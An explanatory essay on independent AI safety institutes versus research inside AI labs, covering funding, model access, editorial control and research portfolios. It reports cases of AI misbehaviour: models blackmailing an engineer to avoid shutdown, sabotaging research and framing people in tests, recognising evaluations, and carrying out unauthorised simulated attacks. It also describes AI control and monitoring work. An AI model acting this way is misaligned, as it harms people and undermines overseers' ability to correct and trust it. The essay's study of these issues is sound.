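# The value of independent AI research institutes alongside those run by AI labs

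## Who does this research, and what independence means

AI safety research is the study of how advanced AI systems could cause harm, whether through misuse, error or acting against the wishes of the people who run them, and how to prevent it. Related research covers the effects of these systems on jobs, politics and everyday life. Some researchers work for the companies that build the strongest models, including Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta. Others work in universities, nonprofits and government institutes. People in the field call the companies labs and the most capable models at a given time, released or not, frontier models.

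A research group is usually called independent if no lab owns or governs it. This definition is useful but coarse as a starting point, because a nonprofit can meet it and still rely on a lab for the model it studies and need the lab's consent to publish what it finds.

### How the division arose

The oldest organisations in the field had no frontier models to study. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit in California, dates from 2000, and the University of Oxford opened its Future of Humanity Institute in 2005. Their researchers worked mostly with philosophical argument and mathematics, which cost little beyond salaries. The Center for Human-Compatible AI, at the University of California, Berkeley, followed in 2016.

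OpenAI also started as a nonprofit, in 2015. According to the Center for AI Safety's *AI Safety Newsletter #53*, it designed that structure, and the capped-profit one that followed, to keep profit motives in check while it developed AI that could outperform people at most economically valuable work. But larger models needed more computing power, which investors paid for. Anthropic, founded by former OpenAI staff in 2021, raised more than $12 billion in four years, most of it from Amazon, according to UKTN's *UK government strikes deal with Anthropic to bring AI to public services* (2025). In October 2025 OpenAI became a public benefit corporation, a for-profit company with a stated public purpose alongside profit. The older structure seemed to make investors nervous, according to *The OpenAI Governance Transition*. The attorneys general of California and Delaware allowed the change only on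 conditions, including that a nonprofit foundation keep a governing role. By then, researchers who wanted to study the largest models closely generally had to work for a company that owned one.

Outside evaluation developed in response, starting around 2022. That year Beth Barnes left OpenAI to start an evaluations team at the Alignment Research Center, a nonprofit. According to METR's *Updates*, the team announced in September 2023 that it would become a separate organisation, and in December it took the name METR, short for Model Evaluation and Threat Research. Apollo Research began in the middle of 2023, according to its *Apollo 18-Month Update* (2024). It studies whether AI systems scheme, meaning that they pursue hidden goals while appearing to cooperate. The British government entered the field the same year with its AI Safety Institute, renamed the AI Security Institute in 2025. The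 institute came out of a Downing Street meeting between the prime minister, Rishi Sunak, and the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, according to The Star's *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (2026).

The early evaluators claimed only a modest role. METR once had to clarify that it had never meant to present itself as an auditor, or its work as meaningful oversight. By the autumn of 2026, METR was publishing reviews of Anthropic's risk reports, and its staff had spent weeks at a time looking for weaknesses in the internal monitoring systems of Anthropic and OpenAI.

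### The kinds of organisation

In-house safety teams, the lab employees who study and reduce the risks of their employer's own systems, work closest to the models. According to Anthropic's *Alignment* page, the company's alignment team develops methods and data for training Claude, Anthropic's family of models, to be helpful, honest and harmless. The team also tests whether the models stay that way, so it looks for faults in a product it helps build. In October 2026 it published a report on unintended actions that Claude had taken during evaluations and internal use.

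A lab-run institute is part of an AI lab, which staffs and funds it, but it has its own name and publishes for readers outside the lab. The Anthropic Institute is the main example.

Industry-funded bodies are slightly further removed from the labs. The Frontier Model Forum, an association founded by Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI, runs a fund for independent research on frontier models. Philanthropies such as Schmidt Sciences and the Packard Foundation contribute alongside the companies, according to the Forum's *AI Safety Fund* page. The Meridian Institute, a separate organisation, administered the grants until it announced in June 2025 that it was closing. The Forum has managed them itself since then, which removed a buffer between the labs and the researchers they help to pay. Labs and their affiliates also fund outsiders directly. Anthropic committed $200 million to external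 work on AI's economic effects in *A research agenda for the Economic Futures Research Fund* (2026). The OpenAI Foundation, the nonprofit that governs OpenAI, plans to support independent testing under a programme that OpenAI co-founder Wojciech Zaremba will lead.

The centre at Berkeley is still a standard example of a university centre. Another is Stanford's Center for Research on Foundation Models, which scores labs on how much they disclose. Some centres have left their universities. The Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI) began at Oxford and relaunched as a nonprofit, a form it considered more flexible.

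The nonprofits differ a good deal in what they do:

- METR measures what AI agents (models that carry out tasks on a computer by themselves) can do, and whether anyone would detect and contain an agent that did something no human intended.
- Redwood Research works on "AI control", methods for limiting the damage from a model even if it is trying to deceive its operators. It also advises Google DeepMind and Anthropic, according to Redwood Research's *Pioneering threat assessment and mitigation for AI systems*.
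- FAR.AI combines research with fellowships and workshops. In January 2026, in *FAR.AI Secures Over $30 Million in Multi-Funder Support*, it announced a new team to develop ways of verifying what labs claim about safety.
- LawZero, which the deep-learning pioneer Yoshua Bengio launched in 2025, is trying to design AI that explains and predicts without pursuing goals of its own.
- Resolution, new in 2026, joins researchers from the British institute with those of Timaeus, a smaller nonprofit, to look for principled reasons, partly mathematical, to expect that a system will behave well in situations nobody can test.

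Government institutes make up the remaining group. The UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI), part of the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology, says it has more than 100 technical staff and tests leading models before their release. Its American counterpart is the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). In May 2026, CAISI signed agreements for pre-release testing with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI, which its parent agency, NIST, announced in *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*.

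### The Anthropic Institute

Anthropic introduced its institute on 11 March 2026, according to *Anthropic Launches Institute to Examine AI’s Impact on Jobs, Security, and Society* (Ekpotu, 2026). It was formed mainly from three existing teams: the Frontier Red Team, which stress-tests models to find the limits of what they can do; Societal Impacts, which studies how people use AI; and Economic Research, which tracks AI's effects on jobs and the wider economy. The institute mostly studies AI's effects on the world. It did not take in the alignment team, and the work of making Claude itself safe stays elsewhere in the company.

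Jack Clark, an Anthropic co-founder who had run its public policy for more than five years, became head of the institute, with the title Head of Public Benefit. Sarah Heck took over public policy as a separate department, so the people who lobby for Anthropic and the institute's researchers now have different bosses. The founding hires came from outside Anthropic. Matt Botvinick, formerly of Google DeepMind, leads work on AI and the rule of law. Anton Korinek, an economist on leave from the University of Virginia, studies how AI could change economic activity. Zoë Hitzig, formerly of OpenAI, connects the economic research to model training. Field reports in *Anthropic is launching a new think tank amid Pentagon blacklist fight* that the institute had about 30 people at launch and that Clark expected the number to double every year.

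Its research agenda followed in May and listed four areas: the spread of AI through the economy, security threats and society's resilience to them, the behaviour of AI systems in actual use, and the use of AI to do AI research (Anthropic, 2026). Anthropic promised more detailed and more frequent figures from its Economic Index, which tracks how people use Claude at work. It also promised research on where society most needs to prepare for AI-enabled attacks, and details of how far AI tools have sped up its own work. Outsiders could attempt the research on preparedness, but they could hardly produce the details of Anthropic's own work because the evidence is in the company's internal records.

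According to the agenda, the institute "will shape the decisions Anthropic makes". Anthropic's examples are the release of data it would otherwise keep private, and analyses of cyber threats that affect how it releases its technology. Anthropic also expects the institute's work to inform the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a group of trustees who own no shares in the company and can appoint members of its board. All of these are advisory roles, and Anthropic did not describe any decision that the institute can block. It also did not state in the launch post or the agenda who approves the institute's publications.

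Field asked Clark what would happen when a finding made Anthropic look bad. Clark answered that the co-founders have "similar values" about disclosure, that Anthropic is a public benefit corporation, and that he and the chief executive, Dario Amodei, had agreed the week before on the importance of transparency. This assurance, which may well be sincere, depends on who currently leads the company. The institute has no guaranteed share of Anthropic's computing power either. Outside the initial training of frontier models, Anthropic divides its computing power week by week according to "what seems most important". Clark did not expect conflicts, and he gave a commercial reason for the work: "People tend to buy trust." Ekpotu thought the institute's success would depend on whether its findings can change what Anthropic does.

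### Four dimensions of independence

To judge how independent any of these organisations is, it helps to ask who funds it, who gives it access to models, who controls what it publishes, and where its staff come from and go next. An organisation is often independent in some of these respects but not in others.

The two best-known evaluators have made opposite choices about funding. METR is funded by donations, takes no money from AI companies and refuses gifts from employees of frontier labs. It does accept large amounts of free model use from the labs, which it needs for its evaluations and its own engineering. Apollo Research's *Our Norms on Security, Science Communication and Conflicts of Interest* (2025) argues that evaluators deserve fair pay and states that Apollo generally asks the party it works for to pay the market price. As safeguards, Apollo refuses fees that depend on the result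 and takes no other grants or investments from a lab it evaluates. In January 2026 Apollo Research (2026) announced that it was turning from a nonprofit project into a public benefit corporation with outside investors, and that it would sell tools for monitoring AI agents. It reserved one of its three board seats for a director who is independent of the company and its funders and may put the mission ahead of other considerations.

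Philanthropic and public funding is less separate from the labs than it looks. Resolution has a single funder, the foundation Coefficient Giving, but its *Announcing our $160M grant from Coefficient Giving* says the next wave of donations to the field may come from the OpenAI Foundation and from people made rich by Anthropic's stock-market listing. The backers of UK AISI's Alignment Project, a grant programme for outside researchers, include Anthropic, Amazon's cloud business, Microsoft and OpenAI. OpenAI's *Advancing independent research on AI alignment* says the company backed the project because no single organisation can make advanced AI safe.

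Outside researchers are most constrained by access. Anyone can study a released model through the public product, but only the lab can give access to its unreleased models, training records or user data. Anthropic's *Enabling independent research on how people use Claude* (2026) describes a pilot from that year in which three outside research groups designed their own studies and analysed the results themselves. Anthropic collected the data for them, so they had to trust the company to do that properly.

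Control of publication, or editorial control, is the power to decide what a report says or whether it appears. It differs from the narrower power to keep particular facts secret. When Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI let METR examine internal models for a public report on risk in 2026, the companies could approve which non-public evidence METR disclosed but, in METR's words, "had no editorial control". A lab that withholds key evidence can still leave a conclusion with little visible support. Epoch AI, a nonprofit that tracks trends in AI, says on its *Support us* page that before entering a partnership it asks whether it will have full editorial independence over anything publishable.

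Staff move in both directions between AI labs and outside organizations. Geoffrey Irving worked at OpenAI and DeepMind before becoming chief scientist of UK AISI, and then left to found Resolution. Adam Tauman Kalai left OpenAI's safety staff in 2026 to start the Institute for Responsible Superintelligence (RESI) with two academic cryptographers. RESI relies on regular visitors to stay in touch with the labs. In the other direction, Carlsmith (2025), in *Leaving Open Philanthropy, going to Anthropic*, announced a move from the foundation now named Coefficient Giving to a job helping to design Claude's character. Former lab employees bring knowledge that outside groups have few other ways to get, but they may also have to judge old colleagues or a company they would like to work for later. Barnes, in *ElizabethBarnes's quick takes*, wrote that METR competes with frontier labs for staff because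 it has to hire people who might otherwise work there.

| | Who pays | Who grants access | Who controls publication | Staff ties to labs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic Institute | Anthropic | Anthropic | Anthropic | All are Anthropic employees; early hires came from Google DeepMind, OpenAI and a university |
| Apollo Research | Labs, at market price; investors; some philanthropy | The labs it evaluates | Apollo, which redacts sensitive information | Anyone with a financial interest in a lab sits out its evaluation |
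| METR | Donors; labs give free model use | The labs it evaluates | METR; labs approve the release of their non-public evidence | Founder came from OpenAI; competes with labs for hires |
| UK AISI | UK government; labs add to one grant programme | The labs, before release | The institute, inside a government department | Senior staff came from OpenAI and Google DeepMind |

Only the Anthropic Institute has the same answer in every column, and the others are hard to rank. METR keeps further from lab money than Apollo does, yet both see unreleased models only when a lab agrees. UK AISI is publicly funded, and in September 2026 it published the unwelcome finding that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, in simulations, carried out unauthorised attacks through the software supply chain more often than OpenAI's earlier models had. But government institutes answer to their governments, and CAISI has renegotiated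 its 2024 agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI to reflect directives from the commerce secretary and President Trump's AI action plan, according to Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety* (2026).

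## The case for doing the research inside the labs

The usual argument for in-house safety research is that people learn about AI mainly by training and testing it, and that a few companies own the systems most worth testing. In *Core views on AI safety* (2023), the best-known statement of this argument, Anthropic wrote that rapid progress in science and engineering is hard "without close contact with our object of study". It thought that researchers who only reasoned about future systems would worry about problems that never arose and miss large, real ones.

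This is a reason to run experiments, but anyone can run cheap experiments on small models. Anthropic therefore gave four reasons for studying the largest ones:

- The most serious dangers may appear only in systems with nearly human abilities.
- Some safety methods work only on large models. Examples are debate, in which models argue against each other before a judge, and Constitutional AI, in which a model corrects its own answers against written principles.
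- Researchers have to learn how a method's effects change as models grow.
- If large models turn out to be very dangerous, convincing evidence of it will probably have to come from large models.

The argument about methods is weaker than it was in 2023, because anyone can now download models far more capable than those Anthropic had then. The arguments about danger still favour whoever has the most capable model.

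In its May 2026 agenda for the Anthropic Institute, Anthropic applied "the same logic" to research on security, the economy and society. It mentioned that software engineering was becoming a different job and that AI was starting to speed up AI research, both changes its own staff could see. The argument works well for AI research, which happens largely inside the labs, but less well for the economy as a whole, because Anthropic is an unusual employer and outside economists can study jobs and wages with public statistics.

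OpenAI makes a narrower case for doing research inside the labs. When it announced its grant to the Alignment Project, it said that labs are uniquely placed to do alignment research that needs frontier models and a lot of computing power. It conceded that labs have no comparative advantage in many other kinds of useful research, and it wanted outsiders to pursue conceptual and theoretical ideas. How much research has to happen inside a lab depends on four things that insiders have: unreleased models, control over training, data on how people use the models, and a presence in the company when it makes decisions.

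### Unreleased models

*Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) reports that Claude 4, in 2025, was the first model family Anthropic assessed for alignment during training. The assessment exposed several faults. The models had become easier to talk out of their safeguards, and in fictional test scenarios they sometimes blackmailed an engineer to avoid being shut down. An outside group that receives a model shortly before launch might find the same faults, but the lab would have much less time to correct them.

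Insiders can also study what happens inside a model as it works, which is called interpretability research. This is becoming more important. Lindsey (2026) reported in *Interpretability team priorities update* that Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning, so people who can read only its text may miss more. Lindsey's team at Anthropic also helps investigate incidents such as attacks by AI models on real computer systems, where the explanation often depends on what the model was "thinking" when it acted.

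Claude Sonnet 4.5 shows how a test score can mislead people who lack inside knowledge. The model scored 0% on Anthropic's tests for misalignment, according to the talk *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability*, but Anthropic's interpretability researchers found that it had become much better at recognising tests. Kutasov and colleagues later disclosed that Sonnet 4.5 and the smaller Haiku 4.5 were the only released models Anthropic had trained on scenarios resembling the blackmail test. An outside evaluator might have noticed that the model recognised tests, but could not have known what was in its training data.

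Labs could share most of this advantage. They already let UK AISI and METR examine some unreleased models, and they could let more outsiders study a model's internal activity or describe in more detail what they trained it on. Their security concern is legitimate, since a company cannot take back a stolen model. Even with generous access, though, outside researchers can study a model only when the lab invites them, while an in-house team can follow it through months of training.

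### Control over training

Only the company that owns a model can decide how to train it. *Teaching Claude Why* describes how Anthropic's researchers used that power after they found the blackmail problem.

Kutasov and colleagues considered three explanations for the blackmail. Anthropic's training in good behaviour might have rewarded it by accident, the model might have picked it up from training meant to improve its abilities, or the safety training might have had gaps. They came to favour the last explanation, because nearly all of Claude 4's safety training was conversations, whereas the test put the model to work as an agent with tools. They think the model responded to this unfamiliar situation by falling back on what it had absorbed from its original training text, including science fiction about badly behaved AI.

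They then trained copies of Claude Sonnet 4 on different data and measured how often each copy blackmailed someone, sabotaged research or framed someone for a crime. Training on about 10,000 examples of an AI behaving well in similar scenarios lowered the average rate of misbehaviour only from 22% to 15%. When the AI in the examples also reasoned about its ethics and values, the rate fell to about 3%, and a larger set of these examples lowered it to about 1%.

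Another kind of training data showed an AI advising a user who faces an ethical dilemma. Three million tokens (words or parts of words) of this data matched the result from 85 million tokens of test-like scenarios. The model trained on advice also did best in a separate, broader audit, which suggests that it had learned something more general than how to pass one test. The result depended heavily on the quality of the advice. Claude had rewritten each answer to fit its constitution, Anthropic's statement of how Claude should act and why, and without this step the rate rose to 19%.

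The researchers also trained models on documents about the constitution and on stories about AIs that behave well. In one experiment this cut the blackmail rate from 65% to 19%, although the stories were not about blackmail. Anthropic has used these techniques on every model it has released since Claude Opus 4.5.

Kutasov and colleagues experimented mostly on small and mid-sized models, could not rule out harmful behaviour that their tests would miss, and warned that other labs might get different results. Seven months later Lindsey wrote that alignment training "often generalizes poorly" and that efforts to shape Claude's character often change its behaviour only in narrow contexts. This is compatible with the May findings, in which training on test-like scenarios clearly failed to improve results on the broader audit. But it makes the success of the advice data look more like a promising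 exception than a solution. Being able to change the training helps researchers discover such failures sooner, but they may still not know how to fix them.

Much of this kind of research does not need a lab's resources. In *Model Spec Midtraining*, Li, Wichers and colleagues (2026) substantially reduced the same kind of misbehaviour by training models on documents about their intended values before the usual alignment training, and they released their code. In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-Characterized Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, 2026), AI agents devised training methods for ten faults, including deception and flattery, and each training run took about half an hour on one graphics chip. The best methods also worked on models up to 4.7 times larger and beat those of 28 experienced human researchers who had up to eight hours each. Both projects came out of Anthropic's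 fellowship programme, but many university groups could afford experiments of this size.

Researchers can run more experiments inside a lab. A commenter on *Reasons for and against working on technical AI safety*, an essay by a researcher about to join a lab's safety team, recalled that some teams at Microsoft had the equivalent of about two older graphics chips. Labs could lend outsiders computing power or pay for it if they chose, but they are much less likely to give outsiders a say in how they train their products. An outside group may invent a better way to train Claude, but only Anthropic can use it on Claude.

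### Usage data and the Economic Index

Labs also have records of what people ask their models to do, so they can measure behaviour so rare that a survey could hardly measure it. Before the American midterm elections, Anthropic analysed 250,000 conversations from a single week to improve its election safeguards, according to *Preparing for the 2026 US midterms* (2026). About 0.01% of American conversations included a request for advice on whom or what to vote for, and about 0.002% broke the company's election rules.

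The Anthropic Economic Index is the main attempt to turn such records into public information. It began in February 2025 with a sample of about a million conversations from a seven-day period, according to Axios' *Anthropic's "index" tracks AI economy* (2025). A tool called Clio analysed them in a way meant to protect users' privacy. Computing and mathematical work, mainly software engineering, made up 37.2% of the queries.

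Anthropic has since made the Index more detailed. The January edition (Anthropic, 2026) added measures of how complex the tasks were, how skilled the user and the AI were, how much freedom Claude had, whether it succeeded, and whether the use was for work, education or personal purposes. Anthropic produced these measures by asking Claude questions about anonymised transcripts, so Claude was in effect assessing its own work. The March edition (Anthropic, 2026) still relied on a sample from about one week, 5 to 12 February.

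For the June edition, Anthropic (2026) sampled conversations every day and broke the results down by product. It also linked usage to survey answers from about 9,700 people, which an outsider with only a questionnaire could not have done. The people who delegated most to Claude were the most optimistic about their pay and job security, contrary to a common expectation. But the respondents were regular Claude users who chose to answer a survey, and about 30% worked in computing or mathematics, compared with 4% of American workers. The survey could not include people who had lost work to AI and did not use Claude.

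People outside Anthropic use its Economic Index. Slator's *New Anthropic Economic Index Translation Data 2026* (2026) compared two editions and found that translation had risen from 0.63% to 0.71% of Claude's use. According to *Anthropic Economic Index*, a reference page about the data, the economist Erik Brynjolfsson and colleagues used the Index in their 2025 "Canaries" paper on AI and employment. They drew on its distinction, for each occupation, between automation, where people hand over a task, and augmentation, where they work on it with Claude.

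These researchers had to work with categories Anthropic had chosen. In describing its pilot with outside researchers, Anthropic acknowledged that the analyses labs publish often answer the labs' own questions, and that the public collections of conversations researchers can study freely contain too much casual use. Anthropic's *Societal Impacts* page now links to a public data set from the pilot. Privacy is a good reason not to hand over raw conversations, but the pilot suggests that outsiders can answer many of their own questions without them. Access to this information therefore depends mostly on Anthropic's policy, which it could loosen or tighten at any time.

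### Being present when decisions are made

In 2023 Anthropic argued that research alone was not enough, and that an organisation also needed to know how to build the latest findings into real systems quickly. *Reasons for and against working on technical AI safety* explains why this might favour insiders. An outsider's idea helps only if people at a lab read it, believe it and change what they are doing. Inside the lab, a manager has the job of persuading the people responsible for the model. The difference matters most if very powerful AI arrives soon, since outside ideas would then have little time to spread.

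Insiders can also argue with their colleagues before they argue in public. Evan Hubinger, a researcher at Anthropic, wrote *Alignment remains a hard, unsolved problem* (2025) for colleagues about a month before publishing a version of it. In it, he warned that alignment may become much harder even though current models seem fairly well aligned. He thanked Jared Kaplan, an Anthropic co-founder, among others, for discussion and comments. This is unusually good access to someone with power over the company's plans, although the essay is not evidence that any plan changed.

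Sceptics, some of whom want safety researchers to leave the labs, reply that most employees have nothing like Hubinger's position. Companies keep their most sensitive information for senior staff, and will probably restrict it further as the stakes rise. A junior researcher who joins to raise the alarm may never see the alarming evidence. A whistleblower may also get only one chance, because the company can then move them away from sensitive projects. Influencing the company takes seniority too, and people who stay long enough to gain it may have adopted the company's outlook by then.

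People who chose to join a lab accept part of this. *Reasons for and against working on technical AI safety* warns that changing a lab is "probably far harder than you think", and notes that some very senior people left OpenAI in spring 2024 because they no longer trusted its leaders to give safety enough priority. So seniority is not enough either. As evidence that employees do have power, the paper says their support returned Sam Altman to the head of OpenAI in 2023. Staff acting together can therefore decide who runs a lab, but in that case they used their power against the board that was supposed to oversee Altman.

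A more modest defence, made by one commenter on the essay, is that if a safety-minded applicant declines a job, the lab will probably hire someone who cares less about safety. But far more people want these jobs than the labs can hire, according to the essay, and if the next candidate is equally careful and nearly as skilled, joining makes little difference. New employees should also expect to work mostly on other people's plans. A lab researcher replied that they had enjoyed a "shocking amount of research freedom", but called their experience unrepresentative. Another commenter pointed out that labs sometimes stop staff from publishing.

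A researcher's influence inside a lab probably depends as much on their particular job as on their rank. Carlsmith joined Anthropic to help design Claude's character and constitution, and experiments by Kutasov and colleagues indicate that training on documents about the constitution changes how Claude acts. Someone who helps write the constitution can therefore affect the model without running the company. A specialist on another team may have excellent access to models but almost no say over what Anthropic does with them.

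Safety researchers who rely on access to the best models also need their employer to keep up in the race to build them. *The Checklist*, an insider's plan for Anthropic's safety work, says the work depends largely on access to frontier technology, and lists a shortage of computing power and a failed training run among the threats to it. Anthropic admitted in 2023 that research done for safety could speed up the spread of dangerous technology. Critics think this has happened. A summary in *What could be more topical on the EAF* relays the accusation that Anthropic's leaders gave early investors and staff the impression that the company would not push the frontier, and later released models that did.

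## The case for independent groups as a source of different research

Labs have the best models and the most computing power, but they do not use them on every important question. Many people outside the labs, and some inside, think independent groups are most valuable when they do work that labs leave undone. This work includes theory, research that may take many years, questions whose answers would not improve a product, and methods that would still help if today's methods failed.

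Resolution made this case most fully in its launch post, which said that most safety research at the labs had "collapsed into too few total bets", most of them purely experimental. Joining a lab would have given its founders access to models and a view of the training process. They said they stayed outside because they expected urgent work on the next model to displace unusual ideas, even if a lab promised to let them pursue those ideas. They also thought "it is easier to be loud from the outside" if they discovered that alignment is harder than the labs hope.

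Some people at the labs agree. OpenAI conceded that labs have no advantage in many kinds of research, and added that outside work would matter most if today's dominant methods stopped working as models grew. Jack Clark, the head of the Anthropic Institute, also welcomed the new group. Clark (2026) wrote in *Import AI 461* that such organisations improve the chances of finding better alignment methods and remain independent enough to raise the alarm if labs do something dangerous.

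### What the theorists hope to find

Labs mostly judge a model's safety by testing it and training away the faults they find. Resolution calls this "essentially reactive", because the methods may work without anyone knowing when they will fail. It argues for seeking principled reasons for confidence instead.

One such reason would be a better scientific account of how neural networks learn. If researchers understood the effects of training data and methods well enough, they could rule out some bad outcomes in advance. Another would be an asymptotic guarantee, which is a proof that a training method makes unsafe behaviour tolerably rare if training is long enough and uses enough data. Mathematicians have such proofs for some simpler learning algorithms but not for neural networks. Resolution does not expect to close that gap, but it plans to prove guarantees under simplifying assumptions and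 then bring real training as close to those assumptions as it can.

Game theory and learning theory may need to be used together. In debate, for example, game theory might show that honest arguments win once neither model can do better by changing its strategy. That result doesn't help if ordinary training never reaches that point, and learning theory may be able to settle whether it does. This is why Resolution wants the specialists in one organisation. Separate groups that exchanged ideas every six months would have very few exchanges if superintelligence (AI far more capable than people) arrived in a few years.

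Other projects are even further from current products. In *Resolution has a new Agent Foundations team*, Gillen describes research in the tradition of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute. The team is trying to build new theory for understanding minds, including what concepts are, when one agent should trust another, and what the foundations of game theory should be.

RESI takes cryptography as its model. Early codes were repeatedly broken and patched. Then cryptographers defined precisely what security meant and invented methods that met the definition under stated mathematical assumptions, and those methods have withstood decades of attack. RESI hopes to do the same for AI safety, because testing can find failures but cannot show that a whole class of them is absent. It would also consider it progress to prove that some safety goal is unattainable.

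The comparison with cryptography has limits. *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective* (Dung and Mai, 2025) points out that a formal definition of safety may be too narrow, so a system could satisfy it and still cause a catastrophe. A provably safe system might also perform too poorly for anyone to use it.

### Whether lab research has narrowed

Resolution did not publish a count to support its claim about the labs. The closest is an older one in *Mapping Technical Safety Research at AI Companies* (Delaney, Guest and Williams, 2024), which covers 80 papers on safe AI development that Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI published between January 2022 and July 2024, and assigns each to one approach. Improving human feedback had 31 papers, interpretability had 19, making models robust to unusual inputs had 10, and safety evaluations had 9. The other seven approaches had 11 papers in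 total. Safety by design, the search for alternatives to today's way of building AI that would be safer from the start, had two. AI control and multi-agent safety, the study of what happens when AI systems interact, had none. Of Resolution's interests, agent foundations belongs under safety by design, but the paper counts debate as a way of improving human feedback.

Delaney and colleagues attributed much of this to companies' incentives to do research that improves their reputation, makes it easier to comply with regulation, or makes their products more useful. Training on human feedback began as a safety technique, but it also makes chatbots more helpful and less likely to insult customers. Safety by design would bring a company few of these benefits in the near future, so they expected it to progress slowly without money or effort from governments, philanthropists or academics. They acknowledged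 that their count missed unpublished research, as well as relevant multi-agent work by DeepMind that fell outside their search.

Since then, two labs have redirected their interpretability research towards nearer-term goals. Nanda, Engels and colleagues (2025) reported in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* that their team at Google DeepMind had moved from ambitious reverse-engineering of models to problems it could attack directly. A year later, Lindsey described a similar change at Anthropic, from a long-term attempt to understand models fully to work likely to help immediately or within 6 to 18 months. Anthropic's team kept some basic science, and it had good reasons to change, since newer models' reasoning is less readable and incidents need to be investigated. Each decision makes sense for the lab that made it, but together they leave more of the long-term work to outsiders. Resolution's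 founders wanted to avoid roughly this pressure towards short-term work.

### The portfolio argument

Having few approaches is dangerous mainly if they are likely to fail for the same reason. Suppose, for illustration, that labs are pursuing five approaches to alignment, each with a 10% chance of working. If the five are independent, the chance that all of them fail is 0.9⁵, or about 59%, so the chance that at least one works is about 41%. If they all depend on the same assumption, so that either all of them work or none do, that chance is only 10%.

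Now suppose a funder can add one more approach, either another of the same kind, also with a 10% chance of working, or an unrelated one with a 5% chance. The table includes a middle case, in which the labs' shared assumption has a 50% chance of being true and, if it is, each approach has an independent 20% chance of working.

| How the labs' five approaches are related (illustrative) | Chance that at least one works | Gain from a sixth of the same kind | Gain from an unrelated approach |
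|---|---|---|---|
| Independent | 41% | 5.9 points | 3.0 points |
| Partly dependent on a shared assumption | 34% | 3.3 points | 3.3 points |
| Stand or fall together | 10% | None | 4.5 points |

If the labs' approaches are independent, the funder should choose the more promising idea. In the middle case, an outside idea that is half as likely to work as a lab's is worth just as much. If the labs' approaches all succeed or fail together, only the outside idea adds to the chance of success.

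Dung and Mai checked seven alignment techniques against seven general conditions under which a technique might fail, to see how far their weaknesses overlap. The three techniques that fit most easily into current training (learning from human feedback, learning from AI feedback, and using a weaker system to supervise a stronger one) shared almost all their weaknesses. For instance, all three could fail if a model learned early in training to fake good behaviour, or if judging an answer turned out to be about as hard as producing it.

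The labs' position is somewhat better than this suggests, because an interpretability-based technique had few of the same weaknesses, and interpretability was the labs' second-largest category in 2024. But every technique except one depended on models generalising safely from their training, which is the problem Resolution wants to solve. The exception was Scientist AI, Yoshua Bengio's proposed system without goals of its own. Dung and Mai expect such a system to be much less capable than ordinary models for the foreseeable future. They think labs racing each other are unlikely to accept lower capability, but that publicly funded projects might.

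Dung and Mai see some of the neglected work as suited to labs. They would like to see debate combined with ordinary training, and they think labs are best placed to try this because labs already have the infrastructure. Dung and Mai reached their conclusions by reasoning rather than experiment and call the analysis "highly exploratory", so it is better evidence that overlap matters than of how much overlap there is.

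The portfolio argument also applies to Resolution. Its projects differ in their mathematics, but they all rely on using AI to speed up research, and the group is "not confident that automation will work in time". They also share a research leader and, for now, a funder. To limit this problem, Resolution gives its research directors wide freedom. It has also set aside a small part of its first grant for research elsewhere. The portfolio argument therefore supports several independent groups more strongly than one large one.

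### What universities study

Comparing labs with universities favours outsiders less than the argument might suggest. In *Real-World Gaps in AI Governance Research*, Strauss, Moure and colleagues (2025) gathered 9,439 papers on generative AI from five companies (Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI) and six American universities, covering January 2020 to March 2025. With the help of an AI model, they classed 1,178 of these papers as research on safety and reliability. They also searched titles and abstracts for words associated with high-risk uses, and divided the credit for each paper among its authors' institutions.

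The universities published about 2.3 papers on generative AI for every one from the companies. The gap was much wider on misinformation, with 53 university papers to the companies' 8, and on medical uses, with more than 50 to 9. Research on ethics and bias also came mainly from universities. Strauss and colleagues think companies avoid some of these topics because the findings could hurt sales or be used against them in court.

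Even so, only 6% of the universities' papers were about high-risk uses of any kind, compared with 4% of the companies'. Neither group had a paper on addiction to AI systems or on the relationships people form with them. Academics may have neglected such questions partly because only the companies have detailed records of how people use their products. Companies also devoted a larger share of their papers to safety and reliability, 16% compared with 12%. The figures exclude nonprofits such as METR and come from a keyword search, which is a crude way to tell what a paper is about, but they suggest that working outside a lab does not by itself lead researchers to neglected problems.

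Labs also have more influence over what other researchers read. The companies' papers on generative AI averaged 78 citations, compared with 22 for the universities' papers.

Companies and universities already studied different topics before modern chatbots. *A narrowing of AI research?* (2020) reported that companies specialised in areas such as advertising, recommendation systems and computer hardware, while universities were more likely to study medical imaging, health, and law and ethics.

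Academics also start from different assumptions. In the interviews for *AI Researchers' Views on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (2026), everyone from a frontier lab said their company regularly discussed AI that improves itself. Academics described their institutions as sceptical after decades of unfulfilled promises about AI. Some participants said that labs have a reason to exaggerate because they answer to investors rather than peer reviewers. Scepticism helps correct any exaggeration, but it could also leave universities unprepared for a change that labs can already see beginning.

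### Training new researchers

Universities also train people who are not yet ready to lead research, a role that neither labs nor the new nonprofits can easily fill. Resolution does not currently plan to hire people who need substantial mentoring, and it warned that it may reduce their opportunities by competing for experienced researchers who would otherwise found new groups. It regretted this because healthy sciences have usually got many of their new ideas from contact between generations. Gillen says the agent foundations team will hire interns and junior researchers, but only after recruiting more experienced people.

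Some evidence suggests that universities also connect researchers across the field. *What holds AI safety together?*, a paper by doctoral students, maps co-authorship in 200 safety papers from 2015 to 2025. Anthropic, OpenAI and DeepMind produced the most papers per institution, but elite universities were more central to the network. Fewer than 10% of authors had more than one affiliation across the papers, yet they made up over 60% of the quarter of authors who did most to link others. Most of these people had changed affiliation in mid-career.

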